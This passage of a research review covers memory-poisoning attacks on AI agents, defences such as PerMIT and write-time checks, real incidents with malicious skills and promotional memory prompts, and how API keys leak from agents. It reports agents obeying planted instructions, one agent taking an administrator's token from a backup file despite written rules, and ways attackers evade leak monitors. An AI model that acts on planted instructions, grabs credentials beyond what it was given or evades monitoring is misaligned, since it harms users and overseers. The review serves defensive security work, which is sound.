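| Memora | Facts linked to records of past sessions | 97.9% / 98.9% | 86.2% / 92.8% | 20.4% / 29.8% | 38.7% / 66.7% |

Four of the five systems saved the planted text almost every time, so the large differences between them arose after that step. Graphiti, for example, keeps a record of each session but gives the agent only short statements about how people and things are related. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti stored the planted text word for word but didn't pass it to the agent. Mem0 saved the text less often, possibly because the model that extracts its facts drops some of the instructions.

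An agent may also retrieve planted text without acting on it. With ordinary planted text, the agent acted on about a quarter of retrievals or fewer. Rewriting the text for Letta raised that share from 24% to 64%, although Letta retrieved the rewritten text only slightly more often. Most of the improvement in that attack therefore came from making the text more convincing to the agent.

Letta's results also show that the independence assumption can fail badly. The agent acted on ordinary planted text in 15.3% of later tasks, but all of these tasks fell within 16.7% of runs. If activations had been independent at the same rate, about 65% of runs would have had at least one, given the sequence lengths. The likely reason is that the agent sees one layer of memory in every session. A planted instruction that gets into this layer can affect task after task, while one that doesn't may never have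 any effect.

The planted text had less influence when the later task came from another field. In sequences that mixed all four fields, agents using A-MEM acted on the rewritten text in 22.3% of later tasks in the target field and 3.5% of tasks in other fields. The rate also fell as more sessions passed after the attack for every system except Letta, where it stayed near 15% after more than 30 sessions.

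An established memory gave some protection. In one test, the researchers first loaded memory with about 48 harmless conversations. Agents using Memora acted on the planted text in 5.3% of later tasks, though 45.2% of runs still had at least one such action. Agents using Letta never acted on it. New users, whose assistants have little in memory, may be easier targets than people who have used an assistant for months.

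How often agents acted on planted text also depended on their model. Agents using Letta with GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved the text for every later task but acted on it in only 15.1% of them. With GPT-5.4-mini, the rate ranged from 0.3% on Graphiti to 48.7% on Memora. A company can't choose a safe memory system from one model's results, although Graphiti had the lowest rate with all four models tested.

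### Why deleting the source doesn't help

Once the text is in memory, it can affect later sessions even if the agent never opens the original page again. The text that the agent receives, cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ), depends only on the saved memory Mₜ₋₁ and the new request xₜ. If a website owner removes a hostile page after session 3, new visitors are safe, but the text remains in M₃. Deleting the downloaded file or starting a new sandbox doesn't remove it either, unless the memory was stored in that file or in the old sandbox.

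Deleting the first saved note may not be enough either. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, where a later session retrieves the original entry, from propagation, where it retrieves a newer or rewritten entry that also contains the planted instruction. Propagation can happen when the agent acts on the instruction and the memory system records what it did. Of the sessions that retrieved the planted instruction in the rewritten attack on A-MEM, 63% got it from at least one newer or rewritten entry, and 13% got it only from such entries.

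A saved instruction may also no longer show that it came from outside. A filter that scans incoming documents will miss a hostile sentence that the agent now reads from its own notes, perhaps recorded as a user preference. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agent memory, finds that existing defences against prompt injection protect only partly against memory poisoning.

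As a defence, Huang and colleagues placed a safety reminder before and after the user's request. It told the agent not to save rules from outside sources without the user's confirmation, and to ask before disclosing information because of a saved rule. In tests with calendar rules, the rate at which agents saved rules from PDFs and images fell to between 0% and 6.7%, but the rate for plain text remained at 66.7% on OpenClaw and 84.4% on Claude Code. Once a rule was in memory, the reminder made almost no difference. Claude Code followed the saved rule in 96.7% of trials with or without the reminder, and OpenClaw's rate fell only from 97.8% to 96.7%.

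Pulipaka and colleagues concentrated on stopping the assistant from saving planted text. With a simple warning in its standing instructions, GPT-5.4 still saved 96.8% of the false preferences and beliefs. A warning refined by automated search reduced the rate to 6.2% or less on all six models. When the researchers let the attack adapt to this stronger warning, the rate stayed at 0% for Claude and Gemini but rose from 6.2% to 64.6% for Kimi and from 0.4% to more than 20% for DeepSeek. A defence tested only against a fixed set of attacks may therefore look much stronger than it is. The researchers also had separate models scan documents for planted text before the assistant read them, and the best of these models located it accurately. *MemoryDojo* does not test defences.

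### Attacks outside the laboratory

Every laboratory trial starts with a hostile document that the agent is certain to read, so the success rates don't measure how often people encounter such documents. If one document in 10,000 contained an attack and the attack worked 55% of the time, an agent would be successfully attacked about once every 18,000 documents. Nobody has measured the real proportion, which probably varies widely between, for example, a company's internal files and an inbox open to strangers. The experiments also use later tasks that suit the planted text, and they leave out users who might notice a strange memory and remove it. But real attackers can open accounts with the same products and practise until something works.

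The clearest evidence of real attempts comes from advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to plant promotional memories. The companies all appeared to be legitimate businesses, in fields including health and finance. Many of the links were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asked it to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant received this as a message from the user, so a rule against obeying outside documents might not have applied. Website owners could add such buttons with free, ready-made software.

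Microsoft counted attempts, not how many assistants saved the text or later gave biased advice. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported attacks no longer work on its own assistant, Copilot. The examples of harm in its report, such as a company choosing the wrong supplier, are hypothetical.

Attackers who can already run code on a computer can write to an agent's memory files themselves. Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* describes malware that attackers distributed in May 2026 through 34 software packages aimed mainly at cryptocurrency and AI developers. The malware stole credentials and planted instruction files for Claude Code and Cursor, with the instructions written in invisible characters. Claude Code loads such files automatically, so the attack can work without persuading the model to save anything.

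Attackers have also used OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, to influence later sessions. A skill is a package of instructions and sometimes code that a user installs from a public marketplace. *From Automation to Infection (Part II)*, a February 2026 report by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, describes skills in real use that change what the agent does the next time it starts. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 skills, identified 49 as likely malicious, including one that put attacker-controlled content into the agent's memory. Many of the others stole passwords, card details or cryptocurrency keys directly, which is faster than waiting for an agent to act on a false memory.

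Some malicious skills left other kinds of persistent state. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes skills from early 2026 that set up scheduled jobs on the user's computer. The jobs kept the attacker's connection open after the user removed the skill.

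## How can saved state be limited, checked and undone?

### Discarding state

An agent that keeps no notes can't be misled by a false one in a later session, but it loses much of its usefulness. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured this loss on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants text through one tool call that takes effect in a later session. Without memory, no attack succeeded on any of four models, but their average usefulness scores were only 4–18%. With a searchable memory of stored text and no defence, the scores were 68–99%, but attacks succeeded in 80% of trials on Kimi K2.5, 20% on GPT-5.4, 10% on GLM-5 and none on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

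Keeping less text isn't reliably safer. Limiting the length of this memory cut the attack rate on Kimi from 80% to 10%, but the rates on GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 each rose by 10 percentage points. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 trials per rate, so the two rises could be due to chance.

The expenses agent can't discard everything, because it needs the list of receipts it has already claimed. The company could keep that list as a table of receipt numbers, dates and amounts, and discard the agent's free-text notes. The table would have no field for a sentence about skipping checks, though a false receipt number could still make the agent miss a genuine claim. The agent would also lose useful information, such as which suppliers send duplicate invoices.

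### Partitioning state

A company can instead give each user, task or level of trust a separate store. *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a memory service that gives each user a separate path. The agent's account may use only certain paths, so the service refuses the agent's requests for another user's memory. Microsoft also recommends enforcing such separation with access controls rather than instructions to the model.

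Partitions limit how far a false note can spread, but they don't prevent harm inside one partition. One employee's expenses agent could read the hostile receipt, save the false rule and file the supplier's invoices without needing another user's memory. Separating memory by task would probably help only a little more, since planted text already has much less effect on tasks in other fields.

Boundaries between projects can also fail. Researchers at Cisco found a way to compromise Claude Code's memory that affected every project and session, even after a reboot. Anthropic responded by changing Claude Code's standing instructions in version 2.1.50.

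If an agent searches several stores at once, the harness has to merge the results safely. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for agent memory and tests merging with a rogue store that puts planted entries at the top of its results. When the harness ranked entries by the highest score any store gave them, half of the correct entries dropped out of the top five. None dropped out when the harness ignored the scores and combined each entry's ranks across the stores.

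The drawback of partitioning is that agents can't learn from each other. If one employee corrects a supplier's details, the other employees' agents won't have the correction unless the company also sets up a shared store.

### Checking what the agent saves

Another defence is to examine each entry before it enters memory. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, a July benchmark with 1,227 cases, tested this on ten models against three kinds of attack:

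- **Direct:** one record contains the whole attack, such as a false claim that a company's service has moved to an address the attacker controls.
- **Compositional:** several records each look plausible, but they mislead the agent when it reads them together. For example, one record might mention a new server, another might praise its speed and a third might give the attacker's address for it.
- **Dormant:** a record has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as a rule to send an outsider a copy of every month-end report.

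The table shows how often the agent gave the answer the attacker wanted. The last column shows how often it answered correctly when there was no attack.

| Defence | Direct | Compositional | Dormant | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check at writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Language model judging each write | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
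| Weighting retrieval by source reliability | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Combined defences | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

The consistency check prevented about 89% of the direct attacks that would otherwise have worked, but only 56% of the compositional attacks and 64% of the dormant ones. Compositional attacks are hard to detect by checking records individually, because each record looks like an ordinary fact. A stricter check would also have to reject many true facts.

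Most of these defences barely affected ordinary answers, but a standard filter that rejects improbable text sharply reduced the share of correct answers, to 61.3%, and still let 58.6% of attacks succeed.

How readily an agent saves and loads memories also matters. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, the June study of memory attacks, compared OpenClaw with HERMES, running both on GPT-OSS-120B. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

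HERMES saved the planted instruction in 66.7% of cases and OpenClaw in 34.3%. Once the instruction was saved, HERMES acted on it in 64.7% of follow-up sessions and OpenClaw in 17.4%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results puts the attacks' overall success rate at about 43% against HERMES and 5% against OpenClaw. The researchers argue that eager memory helps agents with long tasks, but they didn't measure the benefit, so their results don't show whether it justifies the extra risk.

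The same study tested four existing detectors for prompt injection. The best of them, PromptArmor, caught 67.7% of the memory attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84.4% of attacks with obvious signs, such as an explicit command to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work. Adapting the detectors to memory attacks helped little, and PromptArmor's overall detection rate fell to 61.6%.

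Munirathinam's software can also hold back a new memory until a person has seen what it would change and approved it. The published tests cover retrieval, compatibility and recovery, but not how well people judge the proposed changes. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts suggests that people who have to approve every new memory may soon stop reading carefully.

### Recording sources and checking again at reading

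Microsoft recommends recording each entry's source, the identity behind it, the time and the model version. The harness can then give less weight to a rule from a stranger's receipt than to one the employee typed. It can't do this if the memory system has merged the receipt's rule into a summary and recorded the agent as the source. Even accurate labels may not help enough, since in Gao and colleagues' tests, weighting by source reliability worked well against compositional attacks but hardly at all against the other attacks.

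AWS also recommends a cryptographic check. When the memory system saves an entry, it uses a secret key to compute a short code from the content. It recomputes the code when it reads the entry, and a mismatch shows that the text has changed. This would catch edits to a stored note by malware that lacks the key, but the false supplier rule would pass because the memory system saved it and computed its code. AWS's statement that such checks catch poisoning attempts is therefore true only of changes made outside the normal saving process.

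In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that good classifiers at session start-up will need to become more common, because a growing share of an agent's context persists between sessions. It didn't report any tests of such a classifier. A dormant rule in memory can look harmless at start-up, before the user has made a request. Checking memories at each retrieval lets the classifier compare them with the request, but delays every retrieval.

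The Trojan Hippo tests included A-MemGuard, which compares the reasoning that different memories lead to. With the searchable memory, it lowered the attack rate on Kimi only from 80% to 70% and did not lower it on the other models. Another defence, LLM-Auditor, did much better, with attack rates of 0–5% and usefulness scores of 68–92%.

### What PerMIT proves

PerMIT, the October 2026 system from Jiang and colleagues, separates trusted memory from untrusted memory. Text is trusted only if the user typed it or it has been approved at a confirmation gate. The main model can't read untrusted text and instead receives a meaningless label, called a handle, for each piece. A separate model with no tools searches the text itself. Before the main model can use an untrusted piece, the gate displays its exact content and source, and a person or another model accepts or rejects it.

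Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design. The first, Action Integrity, covers sensitive tools, which are those with outside effects, such as a tool that files a claim. The theorem guarantees that every value the agent passes to a sensitive tool exactly matches something the user typed or something the user approved for that tool. This holds for any attack on the untrusted content and any strategy the agent follows.

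The second, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, whose untrusted content may differ in any way:

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂)

Untrusted text can't change the agent's behaviour (B) without also changing the display record (DT). B consists of the agent's operations, tool calls and replies. DT is the complete record of what the system displayed, including previews, and of the decisions at the gate.

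The theorems depend on these assumptions:

- **Both theorems:** the harness enforces the rules, labels content by its source, never alters a stored entry and displays content accurately.
- **Action Integrity:** the agent starts from a valid state, and approval means that the user really intends to use that exact value with that tool. A language model acting as the gate could violate this by approving something the user doesn't want.
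- **Reasoning Integrity:** the two runs start from the same state apart from the untrusted content, last equally long, and have the same typed input, random choices and scheduling. The approvals don't have to be correct.

Jiang and colleagues checked the core proofs for a single user with Lean 4, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. They offer the Lean files on request until the paper is published. Some extensions have only written proofs, including the full handling of batch approvals and a scheme in which many users' approvals let others use a shared entry without checking it again.

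Neither theorem shows that an approved statement is true, that the person or model at the gate judges well, or that a real product follows the mathematical model. Both also leave out timing effects and a compromised harness. Approvals don't expire and aren't limited to one task. If the employee approved an amount and an account number separately for the same payment tool, the agent could later combine them in a payment that nobody had reviewed as a whole.

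With PerMIT, the expenses agent couldn't read the false supplier rule until the gate had displayed it. If the employee then approved the rule, the agent could skip the check without violating either theorem. PerMIT would also be inconvenient for this agent, because every amount on a new receipt is untrusted and would need approval before the agent could file it.

On Trojan Hippo, no attack succeeded when a language model controlled the gate. Usefulness scores were 71–93%, compared with 89–97% for a gate that always decided correctly. Even with a gate that accepted everything, only 0–10% of attacks succeeded, so much of the protection in these tests came from the rest of the design. Jiang and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the model at the gate or measure how much work the approvals would take for people.

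### Keeping versions and rolling back

A version history lets the company return to a state from before an attack. AWS's memory service, for example, marks outdated records as invalid but keeps them, so an investigator can reconstruct earlier versions. The company can restore the whole memory to an earlier date, but this also erases everything useful the agent has saved since then. It can instead remove only the bad entries.

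Removing only the bad entries is difficult. In *MemSecBench* (2026), repair removed the planted memory in 86.3% of successfully poisoned cases but preserved the harmless memories in only 62.5%. Finding all the bad entries may be harder than removing them. Gao and colleagues already knew which records were planted, and withholding exactly those records corrected 89–96% of the corrupted answers, depending on the kind of attack. Munirathinam found that information about each entry's source helped recovery most, although the test used the developer's own benchmark.

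*MemAudit* (2026) describes an automatic method for finding poisoned memory entries after an attack. The method works best when such entries are rare. If many false entries support each other, removing one has little effect and the others no longer look unusual. The researchers suggest that rolling back the whole memory may then be better.

Deleting a false memory doesn't necessarily restore the correct one. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that stored a false observation about a button's name, turned it into a factual statement, and then turned that into a short saved answer. Deleting all three memories didn't produce the right answer. The agent recovered it only when the repair system replayed the affected steps with the correct observation.

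### How the published guidance compares with the tests

Neither Microsoft nor AWS reports test results for its guidance on agent memory. The table shows the closest evidence from the studies above, and "none" means none of them tested the recommendation.

| Recommendation | Source | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate memory by user, agent or customer | Both | Only indirect: Yang and colleagues found that planted text had less effect in other fields |
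| Check entries before saving them | Both | Gao and colleagues found strong protection against direct attacks and weaker protection against others |
| Record each entry's source | Microsoft | Munirathinam found that it helps recovery |
| Check memories again when reading them | Microsoft | Mixed results for A-MemGuard and LLM-Auditor, and none for Microsoft's own filter |
| Sign entries to detect changes | AWS | None, and it can't detect a false note saved in the normal way |
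| Keep a history for rollback | Both | Only indirect: repair in *MemSecBench* often damaged harmless memories |
| Watch for unusual memory activity | Both | None |
| Let users view, edit and delete memories | Microsoft | None |

AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* also warns that companies often check only user input and let tool results and automatic summaries enter memory unchecked. The warning applies to the expenses agent, because the hostile receipt reaches it through a tool.

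### Recovering from a false supplier rule

Suppose that on 1 September the expenses agent reads a hostile receipt and saves a rule that invoices from the supplier Northgate need no check. On 22 September, an accountant notices a suspicious Northgate invoice. The company should first stop the agent's scheduled runs, put unpaid Northgate claims on hold and copy the memory and logs. If the agent runs on Claude Code with the default 30-day limit, the log from 1 September will be eligible for deletion in about nine days.

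The company then has to find everything that came from the false rule. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a rollback repairs only the affected items that somebody has discovered. For the expenses agent, the search should cover:

- the hostile receipt, which the agent could otherwise read and save again
- the original note and every earlier version that a restore might bring back
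- summaries that include the rule, even in different words
- records of past work, such as "filed Northgate invoice without a check"
- search indexes and links between memories, since some systems follow a link from a harmless fact to the poisoned record
- scripts, skills, instruction files and scheduled jobs that the agent changed because of the rule
- saved permissions and approvals for Northgate
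- cached copies, snapshots and any memory shared with other agents

Restoring the whole memory to 31 August would remove the rule and any later summaries stored there. It would also remove the record of three weeks of claimed receipts, so the agent might file those claims again. A better plan is to restore the free-text notes from 31 August and rebuild the list of claimed receipts from the finance service's records. The company can then replay the Northgate invoices using the corrected memory, with the filing tool switched off so that nothing is submitted.

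One successful test doesn't show that the rule is gone. If a remaining copy affected 5% of sessions independently, the agent would still pass ten tests in a row about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). It would take 59 tests to bring the chance of passing them all below 5%. The tests should therefore use Northgate invoices that ought to fail the check, because a remaining copy is much more likely to affect those than ordinary receipts.

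Rolling back the agent's memory can't reverse payments that have left the company's account, recall emails that people have read, or take back information that the agent has sent to outsiders. The company can ask Northgate or the bank to return the money, but either may refuse. Employees may also have relied on the false claims, for example by approving a budget, and the company will have to find and correct those decisions separately.

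## Where are an agent's secrets kept, and how does the model come to see them?

The expenses agent has to send an API key with every claim, so some part of its software needs the key. People who worry that "the agent can see the key" may mean three different things:

- The model's context contains the key, perhaps in a message, a file or the output of a command. The model can then repeat it in anything it writes, and the harness sends it to the model's provider again at every step.
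- Code that the agent writes can read the key. A script can take it from a file and send it to an outside server without the key ever entering the context.
- A log or transcript contains the key, so other people and programs may find it long after the session ends.

A key that is in the model's context, the log and the sandbox needs a separate fix in each place. Clearing the context leaves the key in the log, and deleting the log doesn't stop the next script from reading the key in the sandbox.

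A key can also get into a log without the model receiving it. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes CoralOS, a platform that puts each agent's secret in the web address the agent connects to, and whose server logs those addresses by default. The researchers found another copy in the logs within 138 milliseconds of starting a session, because the agent's process had logged its own environment. That copy gave them full access to the agent's session.

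### Six places to keep a key

The table shows which exposures each common storage place permits.

| Where the key is | Does it enter the context? | Can the agent's code read it? | Does it enter the logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes, from the first step | Yes, because the model can write it into a script | Yes, with the rest of the conversation |
| Environment variable | If a command prints it | Yes, in any program that inherits it | If a command prints it or a program logs its environment |
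| Settings file | If the agent opens the file | Yes, if the agent's account can open the file | If the agent opens the file |
| Mounted folder | If the agent opens the file with the key | Yes | If the agent opens the file with the key |
| System keychain | If a command prints it | Only if the sandbox lets code query the keychain | If a command prints it |
| Remote vault | If software fetches it and a command prints it | Yes, once software copies it into the sandbox | If software fetches it and a command prints it |

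A key spreads most easily when it is in the prompt. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, list the places where copies of a pasted key may end up: the conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages. They work for a company that makes a credential vault, but the list doesn't depend on their product.

An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to any program it launches. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an incident in which the title of a proposed code change hijacked several coding agents running in automated build systems. The agents had secrets in their environment variables and leaked them through the code-hosting site.

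Some harnesses remove secrets from the environment before they run a command. By default, Codex drops variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, according to *Codex CLI Secrets Defence* (2026), an independent guide from May. A variable called DATABASE_URL would pass this filter even if the URL included a password. The filter also doesn't stop Codex from opening a settings file that contains the same secrets.

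People publish settings files by mistake. Ganesan cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets, 2,117 of them valid, in settings files for tool servers on public GitHub. Even if the files stay on the user's computer, any program running in the user's account can read them. In 2025, malicious versions of the Nx software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by getting the AI tools installed there to search for them.

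The system keychain is the operating system's encrypted password store. Claude Cowork leaves the user's credentials there and gives its virtual machine a separate token with fewer rights for each session. That token can be revoked without affecting the user's own credentials. An agent running directly on the user's computer may not be separated from those credentials in this way. The personal blog rentierdigital lists ordinary commands that print secrets into a Claude Code transcript, including one that reads a password from the macOS keychain.

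A remote vault is a server that stores secrets and releases them only to approved programs. It keeps keys out of the project's code and makes them easier to replace. But if the expenses agent's start-up script fetches the key from the vault and puts it in an environment variable, any code in the sandbox can read it, just as if the company had typed it there by hand.

OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, in a September 2026 version, gives the same warning about copying stored secrets into the environment. OpenAI's hosted agents need one key inside the sandbox. Generated code can read that key, so OpenAI limits it to connecting the sandbox to OpenAI's service. OpenAI recommends keeping all other secrets outside the sandbox, for example with a credential broker.

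### How one key gets from a variable into the log

Suppose the company keeps the finance service's key in an environment variable. The agent writes a short script that reads the variable and posts a batch of claims. At this point the agent's code can read the key, but the model has received only the variable's name.

The finance service rejects one claim because its date is in the wrong format. To help with debugging, the script prints the whole request when one fails, including the line that contains the key. The harness adds everything the script prints to the context so that the model can work out what went wrong, and this gives the model the key. The harness also writes the output to the session log.

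The agent corrects the date and the claim goes through, so nobody has a reason to look at the error. But if the next receipt contains a hostile instruction to copy the key into a claim's description, the model can do so without running a command to find it. The harness may later summarise the conversation and drop the key from the context, but it remains in the log. A separate memory program might also save the key in a note on how to post claims. Since the company can't be sure of finding every copy, it should revoke the key at the finance service and issue a new one.

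Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, describe a similar leak found in an audit of agent session logs. A debugging command listed the programs running on the machine, and one program's command line included an Azure API key as a fallback value. The key entered the transcript and stayed there for later steps. A scanner that looks only for simple assignments, such as "api_key=" followed by a value, would miss a key written as a fallback value.

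The harness can try to remove keys from tool output before the model receives it. One way is to replace private values with generic labels, but this can make the agent fail its task, because a command with a label in place of a file path or key no longer makes sense. In Xia and Park's tests on 200 tasks, all four models succeeded between 93.5% and 100% of the time without redaction, and 2.5% of the time with these labels.

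Xia and Park's filter replaces each key it finds with a fake one in the same format, then restores the real key when a local tool needs it. Models using the filter succeeded on 89.5–100% of the tasks. The filter caught all 852 credentials planted in synthetic transcripts, while simpler substitution missed 23.5% because some keys appeared in pieces or inside longer strings. Xia and Park don't claim that the filter finds every secret. It also does little about code exposure, since a tool that receives the real key can still read it.

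### What skills and agents leak in practice

Printed output is a common way for keys to enter the context. For *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (April 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a public marketplace. They searched the skills' code and instructions for risky handling of credentials, which left 3,156 candidates.

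The researchers then ran each candidate skill with Claude Code in an isolated container, using fake keys with traceable markers. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times with a hostile instruction hidden in material it had to process. These runs flagged 1,427 skills for manual review. Three reviewers judged 437 of them vulnerable because of the developer's carelessness and 83 malicious, and cleared the rest.

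Of the 437 vulnerable skills, 352 (80.5%) exposed information through their output, mostly in debugging messages. A developer who prints a login token while testing a script normally sees it only in their own terminal. When an agent runs the same script, the harness puts the printed token into the model's context. One skill for Google's office software printed the user's access token and the refresh token, which can be exchanged for new access tokens.

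The 80.5% is 352 of the 437 vulnerable skills, and those 352 make up only about 2% of the sample. By the researchers' criteria, only 200 of the 437 leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The other 237 leaked when the material contained a hostile instruction, but at most once in the ordinary runs. But the study probably missed some leaks, because its code analysis couldn't follow a key that a program had first copied to another variable.

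Some developers had written their own keys into a skill's code. Removing them after the researchers' warning still left the same keys in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies of a project.

An audit of working agents found keys in similarly exposed places. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company. On 11 March 2026, a separate auditing agent found four serious problems on three of the nine machines. One machine's shell start-up file put 12 credentials into environment variables, including a GitHub token and credentials for Amazon's AI service. Another machine's start-up file exported a key for the same Amazon service. On two machines, every account could read the settings file that held the agent's credentials.

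The company fixed all four problems the same day by removing the keys from the start-up files and restricting the settings files to their owner. The restriction keeps other accounts out, but the agent's own account still has to read its settings file, so code the agent runs in that account can read it too. The clean-up also saved backups of the start-up files, which would still contain the keys unless someone deleted them. Credentials also remained in other files in the agents' working folders.

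Maiti designed the company's defences, so this is a self-assessment. Nine agents are also too few to show how common the problem is. The auditing agent creates a new risk because it can log in to all nine machines.

Even researchers testing agents' security can expose keys by accident. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) reports leaving API keys for four AI services in the environment of every agent in an experiment. During one run, an agent listed its environment and printed all four keys. No agent used another vendor's key.

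Agents may also post keys in public. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports 572 strings that looked like API keys in posts by 101 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The researchers found the strings by pattern matching and didn't verify them, so some may have been examples or fakes.

### Why telling the model to keep a secret isn't enough

Putting a key in the prompt and telling the model never to reveal it gives only partial protection. The model would probably comply most of the time, but the instruction is only more text in the context, and a persuasive receipt or user message can lead the model to disregard it. The instruction also has no effect on the other two kinds of exposure. A script can print its environment regardless of what the model was told, and the harness writes the prompt, including the key, to the log.

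Better obedience to the user wouldn't help either. In Anthropic's phishing test, Claude sent out a credentials file in 24 of 25 attempts, and the request came from the user. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. All 25 attempts used one prompt, so the result doesn't show how often other prompts would work, or how easily a stranger could get the file without the user's help.

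After the test, Anthropic's staff discussed the prompt on the company's Slack, until someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. An agent might have followed the prompt as an instruction. The staff added a distinctive string to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

Dhuri tested written rules by adding a 278-word rules file to small coding projects. In some projects, the agent's credential had expired and a more powerful token was available nearby. In all five runs without the rules file, OpenCode, a coding agent running on a DeepSeek model, used a token it had found. With the file, it tried this in only one run. In that run it took an administrator's token from a backup file despite the rules, and a filter outside the agent blocked the request. The rules may have helped, but five runs are too few to tell.

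Maiti also gave the healthcare company's nine agents written rules, such as to treat tool output as untrusted. The paper calls these rules the most brittle of its four layers of defence, because they work only if the model follows them.

### Can monitoring catch a leak?

If the model can't guarantee secrecy, the harness could watch for leaks and block them. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, June 2026) tested three kinds of monitor for this.

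One kind of monitor reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. It reads them at the end of the prompt, after both the credentials and the request. Activations at the credentials themselves don't reflect a request that comes later, because in these models later text has no effect on the activations at earlier positions. A small classifier compares the activations with those from harmless prompts and can stop the model before it writes anything. The monitor can therefore catch a request to encode a key, even though encoding often defeats a search for the key in the output.

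Another monitor plants decoy credentials in the context. No legitimate task needs a decoy, so finding one in the output suggests an attack. Suppose the context contains m real credentials and k decoys, and the attacker picks one at random. If the monitor misses a leaked decoy with probability β, the chance of detecting the attack is

k/(m + k) × (1 − β)

With one real key, nine decoys and a 1% miss rate, the chance of detecting an attacker who picks a key at random is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. But if the context shows which key the finance tool uses, the attacker can ask for that one without setting off the decoy alarm.

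The table gives the results for attacks that take place in one message.

| Monitor | Attacks detected | False alarms on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | 60% | 15% |
| Search of the output for decoys | 30% | 0% |
| Activation monitor | 88% | 1.5% |
| Full system | 94% | 1.8% |
| System without activation access | 71% | 0.8% |

A company that uses a closed model through an API can't read the model's activations, so it would get the results in the last row. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, even the full system would raise about 19 false alarms for every attack it caught.

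The third monitor adds up small leaks over a conversation, because an attacker might extract a key one character at a time. It caught 90% of attacks in 50 synthetic conversations, compared with 12% for a filter that judged each message separately and 6% for decoys. An attacker could avoid it by starting a new session, which resets the total. Chauhan and Revankar call their results preliminary, because they built this set of conversations themselves and, in the activation tests, knew where the credentials were.

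The study leaves out secrets that the model passes in tool-call arguments, an omission Chauhan and Revankar call a severe blind spot. This is a large gap for the expenses agent, because it uses its key only to call the finance service. Anthropic's test also involved sending the credentials to an outside server, not writing them in a reply. Chauhan and Revankar suggest applying the same checks to tool calls before they run, but they haven't tested this. A search for secrets in the arguments would still miss a command that tells a script to read a credentials file and upload it, because the command contains the file's name but not the key.

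## How can an agent use a secret it cannot read?

A credential broker can add the finance key to the expenses agent's request after it leaves the sandbox, so the agent's code doesn't have to send the key itself. If the agent needs a secret only for preparation, the company can use it before the agent starts and then remove it. An attacker who used a hostile receipt to take complete control of the agent would then find no key to copy. Written rules and leak monitors can't guarantee this.

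| Design | Example | Where the real secret is while the agent works | What the agent's code can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup-only secret | Codex cloud | OpenAI's encrypted store | Any copy that the setup script saved |
| Credential broker | Docker Sandboxes | The user's computer, outside the sandbox | A placeholder |
| Vault with a tool proxy | Claude Managed Agents | Anthropic's vault | The tool's results |
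| Handle to a permitted operation | CapSeal | A local broker program | A handle that works only in its own session |

### Removing the secret before the agent starts

An agent may need a secret only during setup, for example to download a private software package. Codex cloud lets customers store such secrets separately from ordinary environment variables. As of June 2026, OpenAI decrypts the secrets only when a task runs, gives them to the setup script and removes them before the agent starts. Ordinary environment variables remain available for the whole task, so the agent can read any key that a customer stores there by mistake.

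A setup script can still leave copies of a secret in files:

- The shell's start-up file may contain one. Variables that the script exports disappear with its shell session, so OpenAI suggests this file for values that should persist. A developer who follows that advice for a secret undoes the removal.
- A package manager may save a login token in its own settings file.
- If the script downloaded a repository using a web address with a token in it, git normally saves the whole address in the repository's settings.
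- Installation logs may contain the same address, or a list of all the environment variables.

If a setup script leaves a copy of a secret on disk, Codex's shared container cache would carry that copy into later tasks, so a company that finds one should clear the cache and revoke the key. A company can check a setup script by running it with a distinctive fake secret and then searching the whole disk for that value, although the search would miss an encoded copy.

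The setup script also has internet access while it holds the secrets, so a malicious package could send them out during installation, before the agent does anything. The agent has no internet access by default.

This design doesn't suit the expenses agent, which needs its key for every claim.

### Adding the secret at the network boundary

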